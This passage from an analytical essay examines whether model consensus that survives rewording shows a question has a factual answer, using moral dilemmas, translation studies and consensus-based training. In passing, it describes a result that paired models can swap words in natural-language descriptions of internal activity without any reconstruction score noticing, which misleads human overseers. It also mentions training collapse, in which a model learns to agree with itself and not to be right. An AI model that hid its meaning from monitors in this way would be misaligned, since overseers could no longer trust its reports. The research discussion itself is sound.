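Moral questions are a harder case, because philosophers disagree about whether they have right answers. Huang asked models yes-or-no questions about moral dilemmas and also had them rate each course of action on numerical scales. The 24 rating formats combined two scales (0–10 and 0–100), three phrasings (whether the course was acceptable, was right or should be taken), two scale directions and the two courses. A model's stance, from −1 to +1, is its average rating of the course that serves the greater good minus its average rating of the one that follows the moral rule.

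The stances changed little with the format. Each model's stance typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 points across equivalent formats, depending on the model and its reasoning setting, but by at least 1.35 points between dilemmas. The models also ranked the dilemmas in broadly similar orders. The table gives four examples, using Huang's short names for the stories. The last column gives the share of people who chose the greater-good course in an earlier study.

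| Dilemma | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3 Flash | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | −0.89 | −0.98 | −0.92 | −0.98 | about 20% |
| Rwanda | −0.67 | −0.86 | −0.73 | +0.99 | about 40% |
| Operations | −0.89 | −0.68 | −0.67 | +0.89 | 44% |
| Rope ladder | +0.14 | +0.34 | −0.14 | +0.75 | 71% |

The Claude and GPT figures are for the models without reasoning. In the Rwanda dilemma, nine of the ten models rated the greater-good option below the alternative at every reasoning setting, although two in five people chose it. A tester with only those nine models would have found a strong consensus that barely depended on the rating format.

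Gemini 3 Flash's answers were just as firm in the opposite direction. Huang read about 20 of its responses to check that it had not misread the scale. Its ratings were high when high meant acceptable and low when low meant acceptable, and its free-text answers favored the same course. Its reasons fit act utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. The other models' answers gave more weight to moral rules.

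A moral realist could say that the nine models had learned a moral truth from human writing and Gemini 3 Flash had missed it, or the reverse. A relativist like Harman would say that the two sides apply different standards and neither is mistaken. Testing more rating formats would not settle this, because both views are compatible with stable answers. Under either view, a stable answer can fail to be true, because at least one of the two stable stances is wrong if the question has a right answer, and neither is true if it has none.

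Huang changed how the models answered but not the stories. The stories are well known, so they may have been in the models' training data, along with people's verdicts on them. The stability might not extend to a new story with the same structure.

### Changing more than the words

Paraphrasing a question leaves its unstated assumptions in place. If all the models' answers rely on the same assumed purpose or definition, a paraphrase provides no basis for a different one. A deeper change to the question replaces the assumption.

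Purpose is one such assumption, because which sentences matter depends on what the reader wants from the text. Nakayashiki and Watanabe therefore also changed the goal in the instruction, asking the model to predict which sentences a reader would mark instead of ranking them by importance. The model kept only 39% of its agreement with itself after this change, compared with 91% after a paraphrase. Testing the paraphrase alone would have made the model's choices look independent of the instruction.

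The new goal may not explain the whole drop. The second instruction also used a different system message and answer format, and the model matched real readers slightly less well when trying to predict them, so some of the change could come from doing the new task badly. Predicting what readers mark is also a different question, and a tester can check the answers against the readers' highlights. A changed answer is reasonable here and shows what the original answer depended on.

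Assumptions can also come from the language in which a question is asked. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave five models the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 62 political statements, in English, Spanish and French. The models rated their agreement with each statement and completed the questionnaire four times in each language. The table gives the average economic scores, where negative numbers are left of centre.

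| Model | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −5.65 | −3.53 | −0.87 |
| GPT-4o | −5.68 | −5.75 | −6.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.71 | −5.81 | −7.43 |
| Qwen-2.5 | −6.28 | −6.28 | −5.96 |
| Mistral Large | −4.87 | −6.59 | −6.18 |

Whether the consensus survives translation depends on what the tester counts as the answer. All five models are left of centre in all three languages, but the one furthest left is Qwen-2.5 in English, Mistral Large in Spanish and GPT-5.2 in French. Across the economic and social scales, four or five of the ten pairs of models swap places between English and another language, though some of these pairs were nearly tied to begin with.

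The shared position on the left does not show that left-wing economic policies are right. That position depends on where the questionnaire's scale is centred, since a different scoring rule could place the same answers further to the right. Combining 18 economic statements into one score can also hide opposite changes in the answers to individual statements.

Poor translation could have caused the differences between languages, so Levy Yeyati and colleagues repeated the test with new machine translations. The new Spanish version worded 55 of the 62 statements differently from the official one, but average answers to the official and machine versions correlated at about 0.95 in both Spanish and French. Of the 13 clearest differences between languages, 12 remained clear and kept their direction. Differences between languages also remained when the researchers paraphrased the statements within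 each language, although particular differences changed in size and sometimes in direction.

Translating the questions thus revealed differences that rewording them within one language could miss, most obviously in GPT-3.5. But Qwen-2.5 showed no clear shift between any two languages on the official questionnaire. Levy Yeyati and colleagues also discuss a 2026 study in which Weeber and colleagues found very few differences across five Western European languages when they used statements from voting-advice websites.

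The number of continents would make a cleaner test than political opinions, because the source of the disagreement is known. If a panel of models answers "seven" in English but gives the usual Latin American count in Spanish, the answer depends on a choice of definition.

The answer "seven" still depends on a definition of "continent" even if the panel also gives it in Spanish. The models may be applying the usual English count in both languages. To check, the tester can ask how many continents Latin American schools usually teach. A model that gives the other count here, but answered "seven" to the original question in Spanish, is applying a default. A more direct test is to state in the question that the Americas are a single continent, which should change the answer from "seven" to "six".

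### Why survival does not make an answer true

Even if factual answers survive rewording, an answer that survives rewording is not necessarily true, because false answers may survive it too.

The sign of the electron's charge is a counterexample. In the eighteenth century, before anyone had discovered electrons, Benjamin Franklin chose which kind of electric charge to call positive, and his choice makes the electron's charge negative. The opposite choice would have worked as well, because swapping the words "positive" and "negative" everywhere would leave all of physicists' predictions unchanged. But textbooks in every language follow Franklin, so a panel of models should answer "negative" however the tester paraphrases, reorders or translates the question. The test would then wrongly class the answer as independent of convention.

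"The electron's charge is negative" is true given Franklin's convention, just as "there are seven continents" is true given one way of counting. The rewording test was supposed to reveal that dependence, and here it would not. A defender of the converse claim could reply that the statement about the electron is still true, but this does not fix the test's failure. It also does not help with the metaphors, since no convention makes "time is a river" the correct metaphor.

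Another defence is to require that agreement also survive changes to the question's assumptions. A tester could ask what we would call the electron's charge if Franklin had made the opposite choice. The answer should become "positive", while the electron's mass should stay the same. This works only because we already know that Franklin had a choice. If everyone who contributed to the training data follows the same convention and nobody has described an alternative, the tester and the models may all fail to think of one.

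Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a related result about a pair of models that share a code. One model describes another system's internal activity in English, and its partner reconstructs the activity from the description. If the first model swaps the words "angry" and "calm" in every description and its partner swaps them back before reconstructing, the reconstruction is just as accurate, but a person who reads the descriptions is misled. Denamganaï shows that no reconstruction score can detect such a relabelling. Similarly, when models agree because they learned the same convention, their agreement cannot show that convention is the reason.

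How much survival tells a tester depends on how often convention-bound answers survive too. Suppose half of the consensuses under test concern factual questions, and 90% of those survive. The chance that a surviving consensus concerns a factual question is then:

| Convention-bound consensuses that survive | Chance that a surviving one is factual |
|---|---|
| 20% | 82% |
| 75% | 55% |
| 100% | 47% |

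Deeper changes can make survival more informative by exposing more of the convention-bound answers, provided that factual answers still hold. In the last row, survival lowers the chance that the question is factual from 50% to 47%. This happens whenever conventional answers survive more often than factual ones. That could well occur, because models often change their answers about facts they have learned only weakly, while they easily reproduce a convention that appears throughout the training data.

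Even the 82% in the first row is only the chance that the question is factual, and the models could still be wrong. They may share a popular mistake, or they may all apply a rule that isn't in the question, as reasoning models do when they consistently choose the gamble with the higher average payoff.

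## What a reversed consensus is evidence for

If rewording a question reverses a panel's consensus, the question may seem to have no right answer.

1. The two wordings ask the same question.
2. If the question is factual, it has one correct answer, which is the same under both wordings.
3. If there were such an answer, most of the panel would give it under both wordings.
4. The consensus reversed.
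5. So there is no such answer.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but anyone who doubts it can reject a premise instead. Suppose a panel of models names Canberra as Australia's capital under one wording and Sydney under another. Australia still has a capital, and the obvious explanation is that the models don't know it well enough, which means premise 3 is false.

### Which premise carries the weight?

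Premise 4 is the easiest to check, because the tester can ask the same question twice. The check matters even for strong models. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) found that closed models changed their answers about as often when the same question was repeated as when its options were reordered, so a different answer after reordering is not evidence that the order affected those models.

Premise 1 fails when a rewording changes the question. In *Wording effects in moral judgments*, people read 15 short stories and judged whether an act was "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy". They were more willing to call an act wrong or inappropriate than forbidden or blameworthy. These judgments are consistent, because someone who breaks a promise through an honest mistake may have done wrong without deserving blame. A tester who treated the four words as synonyms could mistakenly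 record a reversal.

People sometimes disagree about whether rewording has changed a question. Philosophers discuss a case in which Jim can save a group of captives by shooting one of them. In one experiment, 53% of people without philosophical training said that Jim was morally obliged to shoot, but only 19% said so when the story put "you" in his place. Philosophers moved the other way, from 9% for Jim to 36% for "you". The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong thinks it is morally irrelevant who the person is. Demaree-Cotton (2014) disagrees in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, because readers know things about their own motives and abilities that they don't know about Jim's. A tester would have to take a side in this moral dispute to decide whether the two versions are the same question.

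Premise 2 is almost true by definition, but it assumes the question has a single meaning. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Whose face is on the ten-dollar bill?" The answer is Alexander Hamilton in the United States and Viola Desmond in Canada. Both answers are facts, but the question doesn't specify the country. Translating it into French might lead more models to answer for Canada, and the consensus could then reverse without any model giving a wrong answer.

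The argument depends most on premise 3, which requires the models to have learned the answer and to give it however the tester words the question. Models often fail to do so, even on questions that certainly have answers. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), the average model gave more than one answer to 15% to 30% of benchmark questions when the researchers paraphrased them. Faghih and colleagues found that a model that failed under one wording often succeeded under another, which suggests that it had learned the answer but could not always retrieve it.

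Changed answers are also closely tied to ignorance. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* compares accuracy with the flip rate, the rate at which answers change when the options are reordered. A very accurate model can rarely flip, because changing an answer means being wrong at least once. To allow for this, the paper separately analyzes four-option tests with accuracy of at most 75%, where this limit has no effect. The rank correlation between accuracy and the flip rate was still −0.88, where −1 would mean that higher accuracy always went with fewer flips.

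Weakly held answers are easier to change in other ways too. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, a mildly worded opposing opinion had an effect about 40 percentage points larger when the model was nearly undecided than when it was certain. A model can be undecided because it doesn't know a fact or because there is no fact to know, and its answers may be equally easy to change in both cases.

Different mistakes can cancel out in a vote, but premise 3 fails for the panel as a whole when the models share a weakness. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) describes models that tend to answer "no" whatever the question. They said "yes" only 15–20% of the time when asked whether using something would be wise, and in most cases 9–26% of the time when asked whether it would be unwise or a mistake. A panel of these models would therefore advise against using the thing when asked if that would be wise, and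 in favour of using it when asked if that would be unwise or a mistake.

### Four explanations for one result

A reversal that is larger than sampling noise therefore has at least four possible explanations:

| Explanation | Premise that fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The question is convention-bound | None | People asked to imagine a coin toss start with whichever side the instructions name first |
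| The models share ignorance or a bias | 3 | They answer "no" to both "is it wise?" and "is it unwise?" |
| The rewording changed the question | 1 | "Was it wrong?" became "was it blameworthy?" |
| The question is ambiguous, and each wording suggests a different reading | 2 | The ten-dollar bill is American in one wording and Canadian in the other |

A reversed consensus can have more than one explanation at once. Wang and Zhang's survival vote resembled a convention, but the models may also have missed the advantage that each wording left unstated.

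*Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) drew a similar conclusion from the opposite result. It tested models on questions about cause and effect and treated a question as inherently ambiguous if a model gave the same wrong answer to most of its paraphrases. By this standard, 60–75% of the questions were ambiguous, depending on the model. It seems more likely that the models were bad at the task and repeated their mistakes. If changing answers and stable wrong answers both count as signs that a question has no clear answer, only a stable correct answer can count as evidence that it has one, and a tester needs an answer key to know which stable answers are correct.

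### The same argument about moral intuitions

Philosophers have debated a similar argument about people's moral intuitions, meaning moral beliefs that people hold without inferring them from anything else. Sinnott-Armstrong's version, as Demaree-Cotton presents it, goes roughly like this:

1. If our moral intuitions are unreliable in some circumstances, and we ought to know this, we are not justified in holding them there without support from other beliefs.
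2. If moral intuitions are subject to framing effects, they are unreliable in those circumstances.
3. They are subject to framing effects in many circumstances.
4. We ought to know that.
5. So our moral intuitions in those circumstances are not justified without such support.

Demaree-Cotton accepts the first step for the sake of argument but objects to the second. A framing effect makes intuitions unreliable only if it is likely to change a person's verdict, so the size of the effect matters. In one experiment, people read about a man called Nick who lies about a car he is selling, to a stranger in one case and to a friend in the other. Of those who read about the stranger first, 88% judged the lie to the friend to be worse, compared with 66% of those who read about the friend first. Demaree-Cotton subtracts the second figure from the first and infers that 22% of people would have given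 a different verdict if the order had been different.

In the published studies that Demaree-Cotton collected, an average of about 20% of judgments would have changed with a different framing. Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested that a belief is unjustified if its chance of error is as high as 45%. Demaree-Cotton thinks that 80% stability is probably enough to justify a judgment at least provisionally, and expects everyday moral judgments to be more stable than judgments about unusual dilemmas.

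McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, object to the subtraction because a difference between two groups does not show how many individuals would change their minds, since people might move in opposite directions. In the car experiment, 12% did not judge the lie to the friend worse in one order, and 34% did not in the other. The share who would change could be anywhere from 22%, if everyone who changes moves the same way, to 46%, if no one would respond that way in both orders.

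In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) tested the same people under both framings and reported that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. This is easier with AI models, because a tester can give the same model each wording in a separate conversation, where it has no memory of its earlier answer.

McDonald and colleagues also combined 146 experiments with almost 50,000 participants. In studies that gave each framing to a different group, the average framing effect was 0.50 standard deviations. Small studies with weak results seemed to be missing from the published record, and correcting for this reduced the effect to 0.22, which is usually considered small. Their collection includes many versions of the disease problem, whereas Demaree-Cotton excluded the original, reasoning that choosing a program is different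 from judging it morally right.

Rewording a question can also weaken a verdict without changing it. Andow argues in *Reliable but not home free?* that framing effects on the strength of moral intuitions are a problem for philosophers even when people's verdicts stay the same. Similarly, if nine out of ten models choose an option under one wording and six under another, the majority still chooses that option, but the evidence for it has changed.

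### Unreliable does not mean that there is no fact

Neither side of this debate concludes from framing effects that moral questions have no right answers. McDonald and colleagues write that moral judgments can still be justified if people support them by inference instead of relying on intuition alone. Their conclusion is about how people form moral judgments, and leaves open whether there is a moral truth.

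The same distinction applies to a measuring instrument. A thermometer that shows 15 degrees when upright and 25 degrees when upside down is unreliable, but the room still has a temperature. Concluding otherwise would require a reason to think that no working thermometer could exist. A reversed consensus provides no comparable reason, because it shows only how this panel answered these wordings.

McDonald and colleagues infer unreliability because at least one of the two conflicting judgments must be an error. Someone who infers instead that there is no fact says that neither is an error. Both views predict the reversal, so it isn't enough to tell us which is right.

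### How much should a reversal change the estimate?

The strength of the evidence depends on how often each kind of question reverses. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 20% of the questions in a set are convention-bound and the rest are factual. Suppose also that the consensus reverses on 60% of the convention-bound questions and 30% of the factual ones. In a set of 1,000 questions, the assumed rates give:

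| | Reversed | Survived | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention-bound | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Factual | 240 | 560 | 800 |
| Total | 360 | 640 | 1,000 |

A reversed consensus raises the probability that a question is convention-bound from 20% to 33% (120 of 360 questions), and a surviving consensus lowers it to 12.5% (80 of 640). Consensus reverses twice as often on convention-bound questions as on factual ones, but factual questions still account for two thirds of the reversals because there are four times as many of them.

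The same calculation is shorter with odds:

odds after a reversal = odds before × (reversal rate if convention-bound / reversal rate if factual)

Here the odds before the reversal are 20 to 80, or 1/4, and the ratio of the rates is 0.6/0.3 = 2. The odds after the reversal are 1/4 × 2 = 1/2, a probability of 1/3.

The table below keeps the other assumptions and changes only how often factual questions reverse.

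| Assumed reversal rate on factual questions | Chance that a reversed question is convention-bound |
|---|---|
| 5% | 75% |
| 15% | 50% |
| 30% | 33% |
| 60% | 20% |

To be 90% sure that a reversed question was convention-bound, the tester would need factual questions to reverse less than 1.7% of the time. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* found inconsistent answers on 15–30% of questions, but that figure is only a rough guide to how often factual questions reverse, because it counts any change in a single model's answers across several paraphrases. A panel's majority should reverse less often between two wordings, unless the models share the same weakness.

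Using a single reversal rate for all factual questions also hides the effect of difficulty. Models change their answers more where they are less accurate, so hard factual questions could reverse as often as convention-bound ones. If they do, a reversal leaves the probability unchanged at 20% (last row). People are most likely to consult a panel on hard questions, where a reversal is probably least informative.

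A second reversal, found with another pair of wordings, is weaker evidence than the first because the two results aren't independent. If they were, the odds would double again, from 1/2 to 1, and the probability would rise to 50%. But a model that doesn't know an answer under the first pair of wordings won't know it under the second either, so the second reversal was likely on either explanation.

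### Tests that separate the explanations

A tester can learn more by making a change for which the four explanations predict different responses. It helps to balance the order and labels of the options first, in case the answer format caused the reversal. The table's entries are predictions, and nobody has yet run all five tests on one panel.

| Follow-up test | If convention-bound | If shared ignorance or bias | If the question changed | If ambiguous |
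|---|---|---|---|---|
| State one convention, then a rival | Answers follow the stated convention under both wordings | Wordings still disagree | Wordings still disagree | Wordings still disagree, unless the statement also selects a reading |
| Remove the disputed term | Disagreement ends if it was about a definition | Wordings still disagree | Disagreement ends if the term caused the change | Each reading gets its own steady answer |
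| Supply neutral evidence | It has nothing to settle, except which convention people use | Wordings converge, if the models follow the evidence | Each wording keeps its own answer | Each reading keeps its own answer |
| Allow more reasoning | Models may settle on a common default | Wordings converge if the models can recall or work out the answer | Each wording keeps its own answer | Models point out the readings or ask which one is meant |
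| Reward matching, then differing | Arbitrary picks gather, then spread out | Guesses may move too | Little change in sincere answers | Models may move to the most familiar reading |

A test that states a convention in the question needs a control, because models usually accept what they are told to assume. A model told to assume that Australia's capital is Sydney may well answer "Sydney", even though the capital is a matter of fact. The tester should also ask, in a separate conversation, whether each stated convention is acceptable. Models that know the subject should accept both definitions of a natural number and reject the claim about Sydney.

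Removing the disputed term from the question applies Chalmers's method of elimination to a panel of AI models. It has the same limits with arbitrary choices and moral questions.

If the question may be ambiguous, the tester can clarify it in several ways and see whether the answers settle down. Nahum and colleagues describe a measure based on this idea:

ambiguity = uncertainty of the original answers − average uncertainty after clarification

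Suppose a panel's answers about the ten-dollar bill split evenly between Hamilton and Desmond. That is one bit of uncertainty, the same as a fair coin toss. If the models all agree once the question names a country, no uncertainty is left, so the ambiguity is one bit. If their answers still split evenly for each country, the ambiguity is zero, which suggests that the models don't know who is on the bills.

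Nahum and colleagues show that the measure can be wrong in two ways. A model with information about only the American bill may answer "Hamilton" for both countries, which hides the ambiguity. A model may also give different answers to two clarifications that mean the same thing, which makes a clear question look ambiguous. Their alternative is to have a model list the possible readings, merge the ones that mean the same, and measure how varied the remaining readings are, without asking for any answers.

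On three sets of questions, this method scored 63 on average at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The best method that used answers scored 61. Both scores are low, so a list of readings is better used to start a human check than to settle whether a question is ambiguous. The method also can't detect an arbitrary pick, because "name a number from 1 to 10" has one reading but ten acceptable answers.

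Evidence does not always make a model's answers more consistent, even when the question has a factual answer. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) tests whether the probabilities models give for a statement and its opposite add up to one, as they should. Across the full set of tests, showing the evidence made Qwen and Llama models more consistent and a Gemma model less consistent. Adding more information can also widen a gap between wordings that had narrowed. In Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment, two information cards cut GPT-4o-mini's framing gap to 36 points, but four cards made it wider than it was with none. The cards were not neutral evidence, however.

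Researchers who allow a model more reasoning have to confirm that the model used it. When Huang set Claude Sonnet 4.6 to low reasoning effort, the model did no reasoning on 96.5% of calls. At maximum effort, its bias towards an option's position nearly disappeared, going from −0.13 to −0.02, but its bias towards a particular answer word remained. So if the answers to two wordings disagree after the model has reasoned, bias may still be the cause.

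People's moral judgments suggest another way to use reasoning, which is to show both versions together. Expertise alone does not seem to be enough, since Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found that even high levels of academic expertise did not reduce framing or order effects in the moral scenarios they tested. In *Fallible but improvable* (2026), 1,313 people judged five pairs of morally equivalent cases and then judged them again. They were inconsistent on 62% of the pairs the first time, and the table shows how they judged those pairs the second time.

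| Second attempt | Fully consistent | No change |
|---|---|---|
| Cases on separate screens | 38% | 37% |
| Both cases on one screen | 52% | 25% |
| Both on one screen, with a prompt to check for consistency | 51% | 29% |

A tester can also put both wordings in one prompt and ask for an answer that covers both. If the models then agree, the earlier reversal probably happened because they failed to identify the two questions as equivalent. But they could also agree on a question whose answer depends on convention, by applying one convention to both wordings, so the tester should also ask whether the opposite answer would have been a mistake.

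### Two questions run through the table

The first example is a question about a definition, "Is zero a natural number?", reworded as "Is one the smallest natural number?" Suppose the panel answers "yes" to both, so that it counts zero as a natural number under the first wording but not the second. The second example is a question about an obscure fact, "In 1851, did more people live in Ludlow or in Leominster?", which compares two English market towns. Suppose the panel names whichever town comes first, and keeps guessing after the tester removes the effect of order. All the answers below are predictions.

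| Follow-up test | Zero (predicted answers) | Ludlow or Leominster (predicted answers) |
|---|---|---|
| State one convention, then a rival | Zero counts if the natural numbers start at zero, and doesn't if they start at one | No rival conventions to state, so the guesses continue |
| Remove the disputed term | All agree that zero is in the list 0, 1, 2… and not in the list 1, 2, 3… | No disputed term to remove, so the guesses continue |
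| Supply neutral evidence | Given two textbooks that disagree, models report that usage varies | Given the census figures, models name the larger town under both wordings |
| Allow more reasoning | Models mention both definitions or settle on one | Answers converge only if the models have learned the figures |
| Reward matching, then differing | Models choose the more familiar definition, then split | Guesses gather on one town, then split; after the models see the census, sincere answers stay put |

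The answers about zero would fit the convention column, and the answers about the towns would fit shared ignorance. The reward is the least useful test here, because it would change the answers to both questions until the models had seen the census.

A good follow-up test can change the estimate much more than the original reversal did. Suppose a question passes the test if the models' answers follow a stated convention and the models also accept its rival. Suppose too, again as an assumption, that 90% of convention-bound questions pass but only 10% of the others do. After the reversal, the odds that the question about zero was convention-bound were 1/2. Passing this test would multiply them by 0.9/0.1 = 9, giving odds of 4.5 and a probability of 82%.

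The question about the towns could still be ambiguous. The 1851 census counted people by parish and by borough, among other units, and which town was larger might depend on the boundary used. If so, the models' answers would change with the table the tester supplied, and the tester would have to specify the boundary before treating either answer as correct.

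## Using the test to filter agreement in training and oversight

When developers have no answer key, they can use agreement between models as a grade. They can reward a model in training for giving the answer that a panel of models agrees on, or pass an output that several model judges approve. A rewording test could filter these grades by counting agreement only if it holds when the question is reworded. No published study appears to have run the whole filter, but researchers have tested several of its parts.

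For a training question, the filter could work like this:

1. Write the question in six wordings, and check that they all ask the same thing.
2. Put each wording to each of five models ten times, in separate conversations.
3. If at least four of the five models give the same answer under all six wordings, reward the model in training for giving that answer.
4. If the consensus reverses or disappears, withhold the reward and run the follow-up tests.
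5. If those tests suggest that the answer depends on a convention, record it together with the convention, as in "seven continents, counting the Americas as two". The question can return to training once it states the convention.
6. Send everything else to a person.

To filter the verdicts of model judges, the tester would reword the grading instruction and leave the output under review unchanged.

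The test takes 5 × 6 × 10 = 300 calls per question, or 1.8 million for a training set of 6,000 questions, while asking three models once each would take 18,000 for the same set. A tester can save calls by starting with the original wording, which takes 50, and stopping if there is no consensus. If that happens on 30% of questions, the average falls to 50 + 0.7 × 250 = 225 calls per question, and stopping at the first reversal lowers it further.

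Liu describes a scheme for choosing answers that needs far fewer model calls. Two models answer every problem, and the full panel of four answers only if those two disagree. On five benchmarks, this matched the full panel's accuracy with 2.1 to 3.4 calls per problem. A rewording filter can't use this shortcut, because the scheme accepts agreement between the first two models without further checks, and the filter has to check that agreement.

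### Consensus as a reward

Liu also used consensus to train a model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model, wrote eight solutions to each of 6,000 school mathematics problems. For each problem, Liu kept up to two solutions whose answers matched a target, and trained the model on them. Liu then repeated the experiment with a 7B model. The table shows how many percentage points each model gained on MATH-500, a harder test.

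| Target answer | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own most common answer | +1.5 | +9.0 |
| Consensus of three models from other families | +4.5 | +8.5 |
| Answer key | +5.5 | +10.5 |

Training on the panel's consensus gave both models most of the improvement they got from training on an answer key. The larger model did about as well when trained on its own most common answer. Each figure comes from a single training run, so a difference of half a point means little.

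Mathematics suits this method because wrong answers tend to differ. Liu examined the six questions on the science test GPQA where all four models in a panel gave the same answer and the grader marked it wrong. Two of the answers were correct but in an unexpected format. In the other four, the models all applied the same convention or rule of thumb. For example, they gave an enthalpy of formation as 1,900 kJ per mole, whereas the answer key gave it as 11.44 kJ per gram. A paraphrase would probably not change the models' choice of unit, so their answer would pass the filter.

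Rewarding wrong answers does more harm when the errors share a pattern, because a training step adds up the adjustments from a whole batch of questions and unrelated errors largely cancel out. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) found that reversing up to 30% of the rewards at random left the direction of the combined adjustment unchanged, but reversing the same share by targeting the longest correct and shortest incorrect responses changed it. A filter is therefore most useful if it catches habits that affect many questions. Rewording can reveal a habit of choosing the first option, but it is likely to miss a habit of assuming a default unit.

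*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents the existing method closest to the filter. One model answers each mathematics question eight times in its original wording and eight times in a paraphrase. The most common answer to each version becomes the target for the other. The table gives average scores on four mathematics tests, calculated from the published results.

| Training target | Qwen3-8B-Base | Llama 3.2 3B |
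|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, original questions only | 58.6 | 38.8 |
| Most common answer, originals and paraphrases | 59.8 | 40.0 |
| Most common answer to the other wording | 60.3 | 40.9 |

More than half of the improvement came from adding paraphrases to the training set, and the cross-check supplied the rest.

On a second training set, the cross-check did not prevent a collapse, in which a model learns to agree with itself rather than to be right. In one example, a model that had been trained on its own majority answers correctly worked out that the answer was 142, but then answered 0. A model that answers 0 to everything will pass any rewording test. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar collapse on competition problems that were too hard for the model. The model's answers became almost unanimous while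 its accuracy fell to zero.

Another version of Zhang and colleagues' method took its targets from a slowly updated copy of the model and used no paraphrases. It stayed stable on both training sets. Separating the grader from the model being trained may therefore matter more than rewording the question. A fixed outside panel would provide that separation, because the model could not earn rewards by changing the panel's answers.

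### One useful flag in 122

A filter can also reject correct answers. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) gave five open models 120 short word problems, each in three number formats, such as 0.75 litres, 3/4 litres and 750 millilitres. A problem was flagged if a model's three answers were not all the same, and the flag was useful if the majority answer was wrong. In 1,200 trials, changing the format raised 122 flags, of which one was useful. Ordinary paraphrases raised 15 flags.

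But whenever the three answers matched, they were correct, so only one of the 1,200 trials ended in a wrong answer. Even a perfect filter would have flagged only one error.

Harder questions could give a very different result. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 consensuses are wrong, and that the filter flags half of the wrong ones and 10% of the correct ones. Then 150 of its 220 flags would be correct. False alarms would probably become more common, since models are less sure of their correct answers to hard questions. If the filter flagged 40% of the correct consensuses, 150 of its 430 flags would be correct. The filter would also miss more errors if the models' wrong answers stayed the same when the questions were reworded.

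Atta-Duncan's main experiment included a model that made more mistakes, Mistral Small 4, which answered 3,600 problems in two to four formats each. The counts below follow from the published rates.

| | Original answer correct | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer in every format | 3,053 | 10 |
| Answers differed | 435 | 102 |

Keeping only the answers that were the same in every format would reduce the share of wrong answers from 3.1% to 0.3%. It would also discard 435 correct answers along with 102 wrong ones, so about one flag in five would mark an answer that was originally wrong. In the smaller test, a majority vote among the three formats had corrected most such mistakes before the flags were counted.

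Some formats caused false alarms because they made the problem harder. When Mistral was asked for the total length in metres of 11 boards of 330 centimetres each, it answered "3630 meters" instead of 36.3. Its accuracy fell from 98% with the original units to 70% with converted ones. The other four models scored at least 97% with converted units, so a panel's consensus would usually have survived.

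A program that misreads answers can cause false alarms too. Atta-Duncan's first scoring program did not accept scientific notation written with a multiplication sign. It marked GPT-OSS-20B correct on 1.7% of the problems that used such numbers, while the corrected program marked it correct on 98.8%.

### Training for consistency

The main objection to the filter is that researchers now train models to give the same answer to different wordings. Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, describe a method that needs no answer key:

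1. Put each question to the model in 4 to 15 wordings.
2. If more than half of the wordings get the same answer, treat it as the label. Otherwise skip the question.
3. Train the model to give that label under every wording.
4. Adjust the probabilities under the hesitant and dissenting wordings to resemble those under the most confident wordings in the majority.

None of these steps depends on whether the question has a right answer. Suppose a model asked to choose between two equally good restaurants picks Luigi's under four wordings and Fabio's under two. The method makes Luigi's the label for all six. After training, the model may choose Luigi's every time, and a rewording test will no longer detect the instability. If the other models on the panel began with the same leaning, their consensus will also survive rewording.

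In the earlier example, if training raised the survival rate of convention-bound answers from 20% to 75%, the chance that a surviving consensus is factual would fall from 82% to 55%.

Prompting can also make a model's answers more consistent without training. In Lim, Kim and Whang's *DeFrame* (2026), a model uses four calls to answer a question, rewrite it with the opposite framing, write itself a guideline for answering both fairly, and revise its first answer. For example, the opposite framing of "men are more rational than women" is "women are more emotional than men". Whichever framing the model starts with, it considers much the same pair of texts before giving its final answer, so a test that compares its final answers to the two framings can detect little.

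Across eight models, DeFrame reduced bias on BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, by 93% and the difference in bias between framings by 92%. The questions left out the information needed to choose between two people, so the correct answer was always "Unknown". A model that answered "Unknown" to everything would get a perfect score, so the result could reflect better judgment or a stronger tendency to decline to choose.

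Other methods target different parts of the rewording test. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) rewards a model for choosing the same option when the options are reordered, and separately for being correct. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) rewards recommendations that are helpful and equally informative across equivalent prompts, although a request for a recommendation often has several good answers.

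### Does consistency make models more accurate?

Hejabi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on 11 sets of questions with known answers. On average, the chance that two wordings got the same answer rose by 11.6 percentage points. F1, an accuracy score out of 100 that falls if a model neglects one of the possible answers, rose by 8.9. The averages hide large differences between tasks:

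| Task | Agreement before | Agreement after | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag: choose the likeliest continuation | 50.9% | 77.0% | 35.4 | 70.3 |
| ANLI R3: does one text follow from another? | 52.8% | 68.7% | 31.0 | 35.8 |
| WSC: what does a pronoun refer to? | 74.3% | 75.2% | 42.4 | 41.7 |
| WiC: does a word mean the same in two sentences? | 85.0% | 87.0% | 11.5 | 10.0 |

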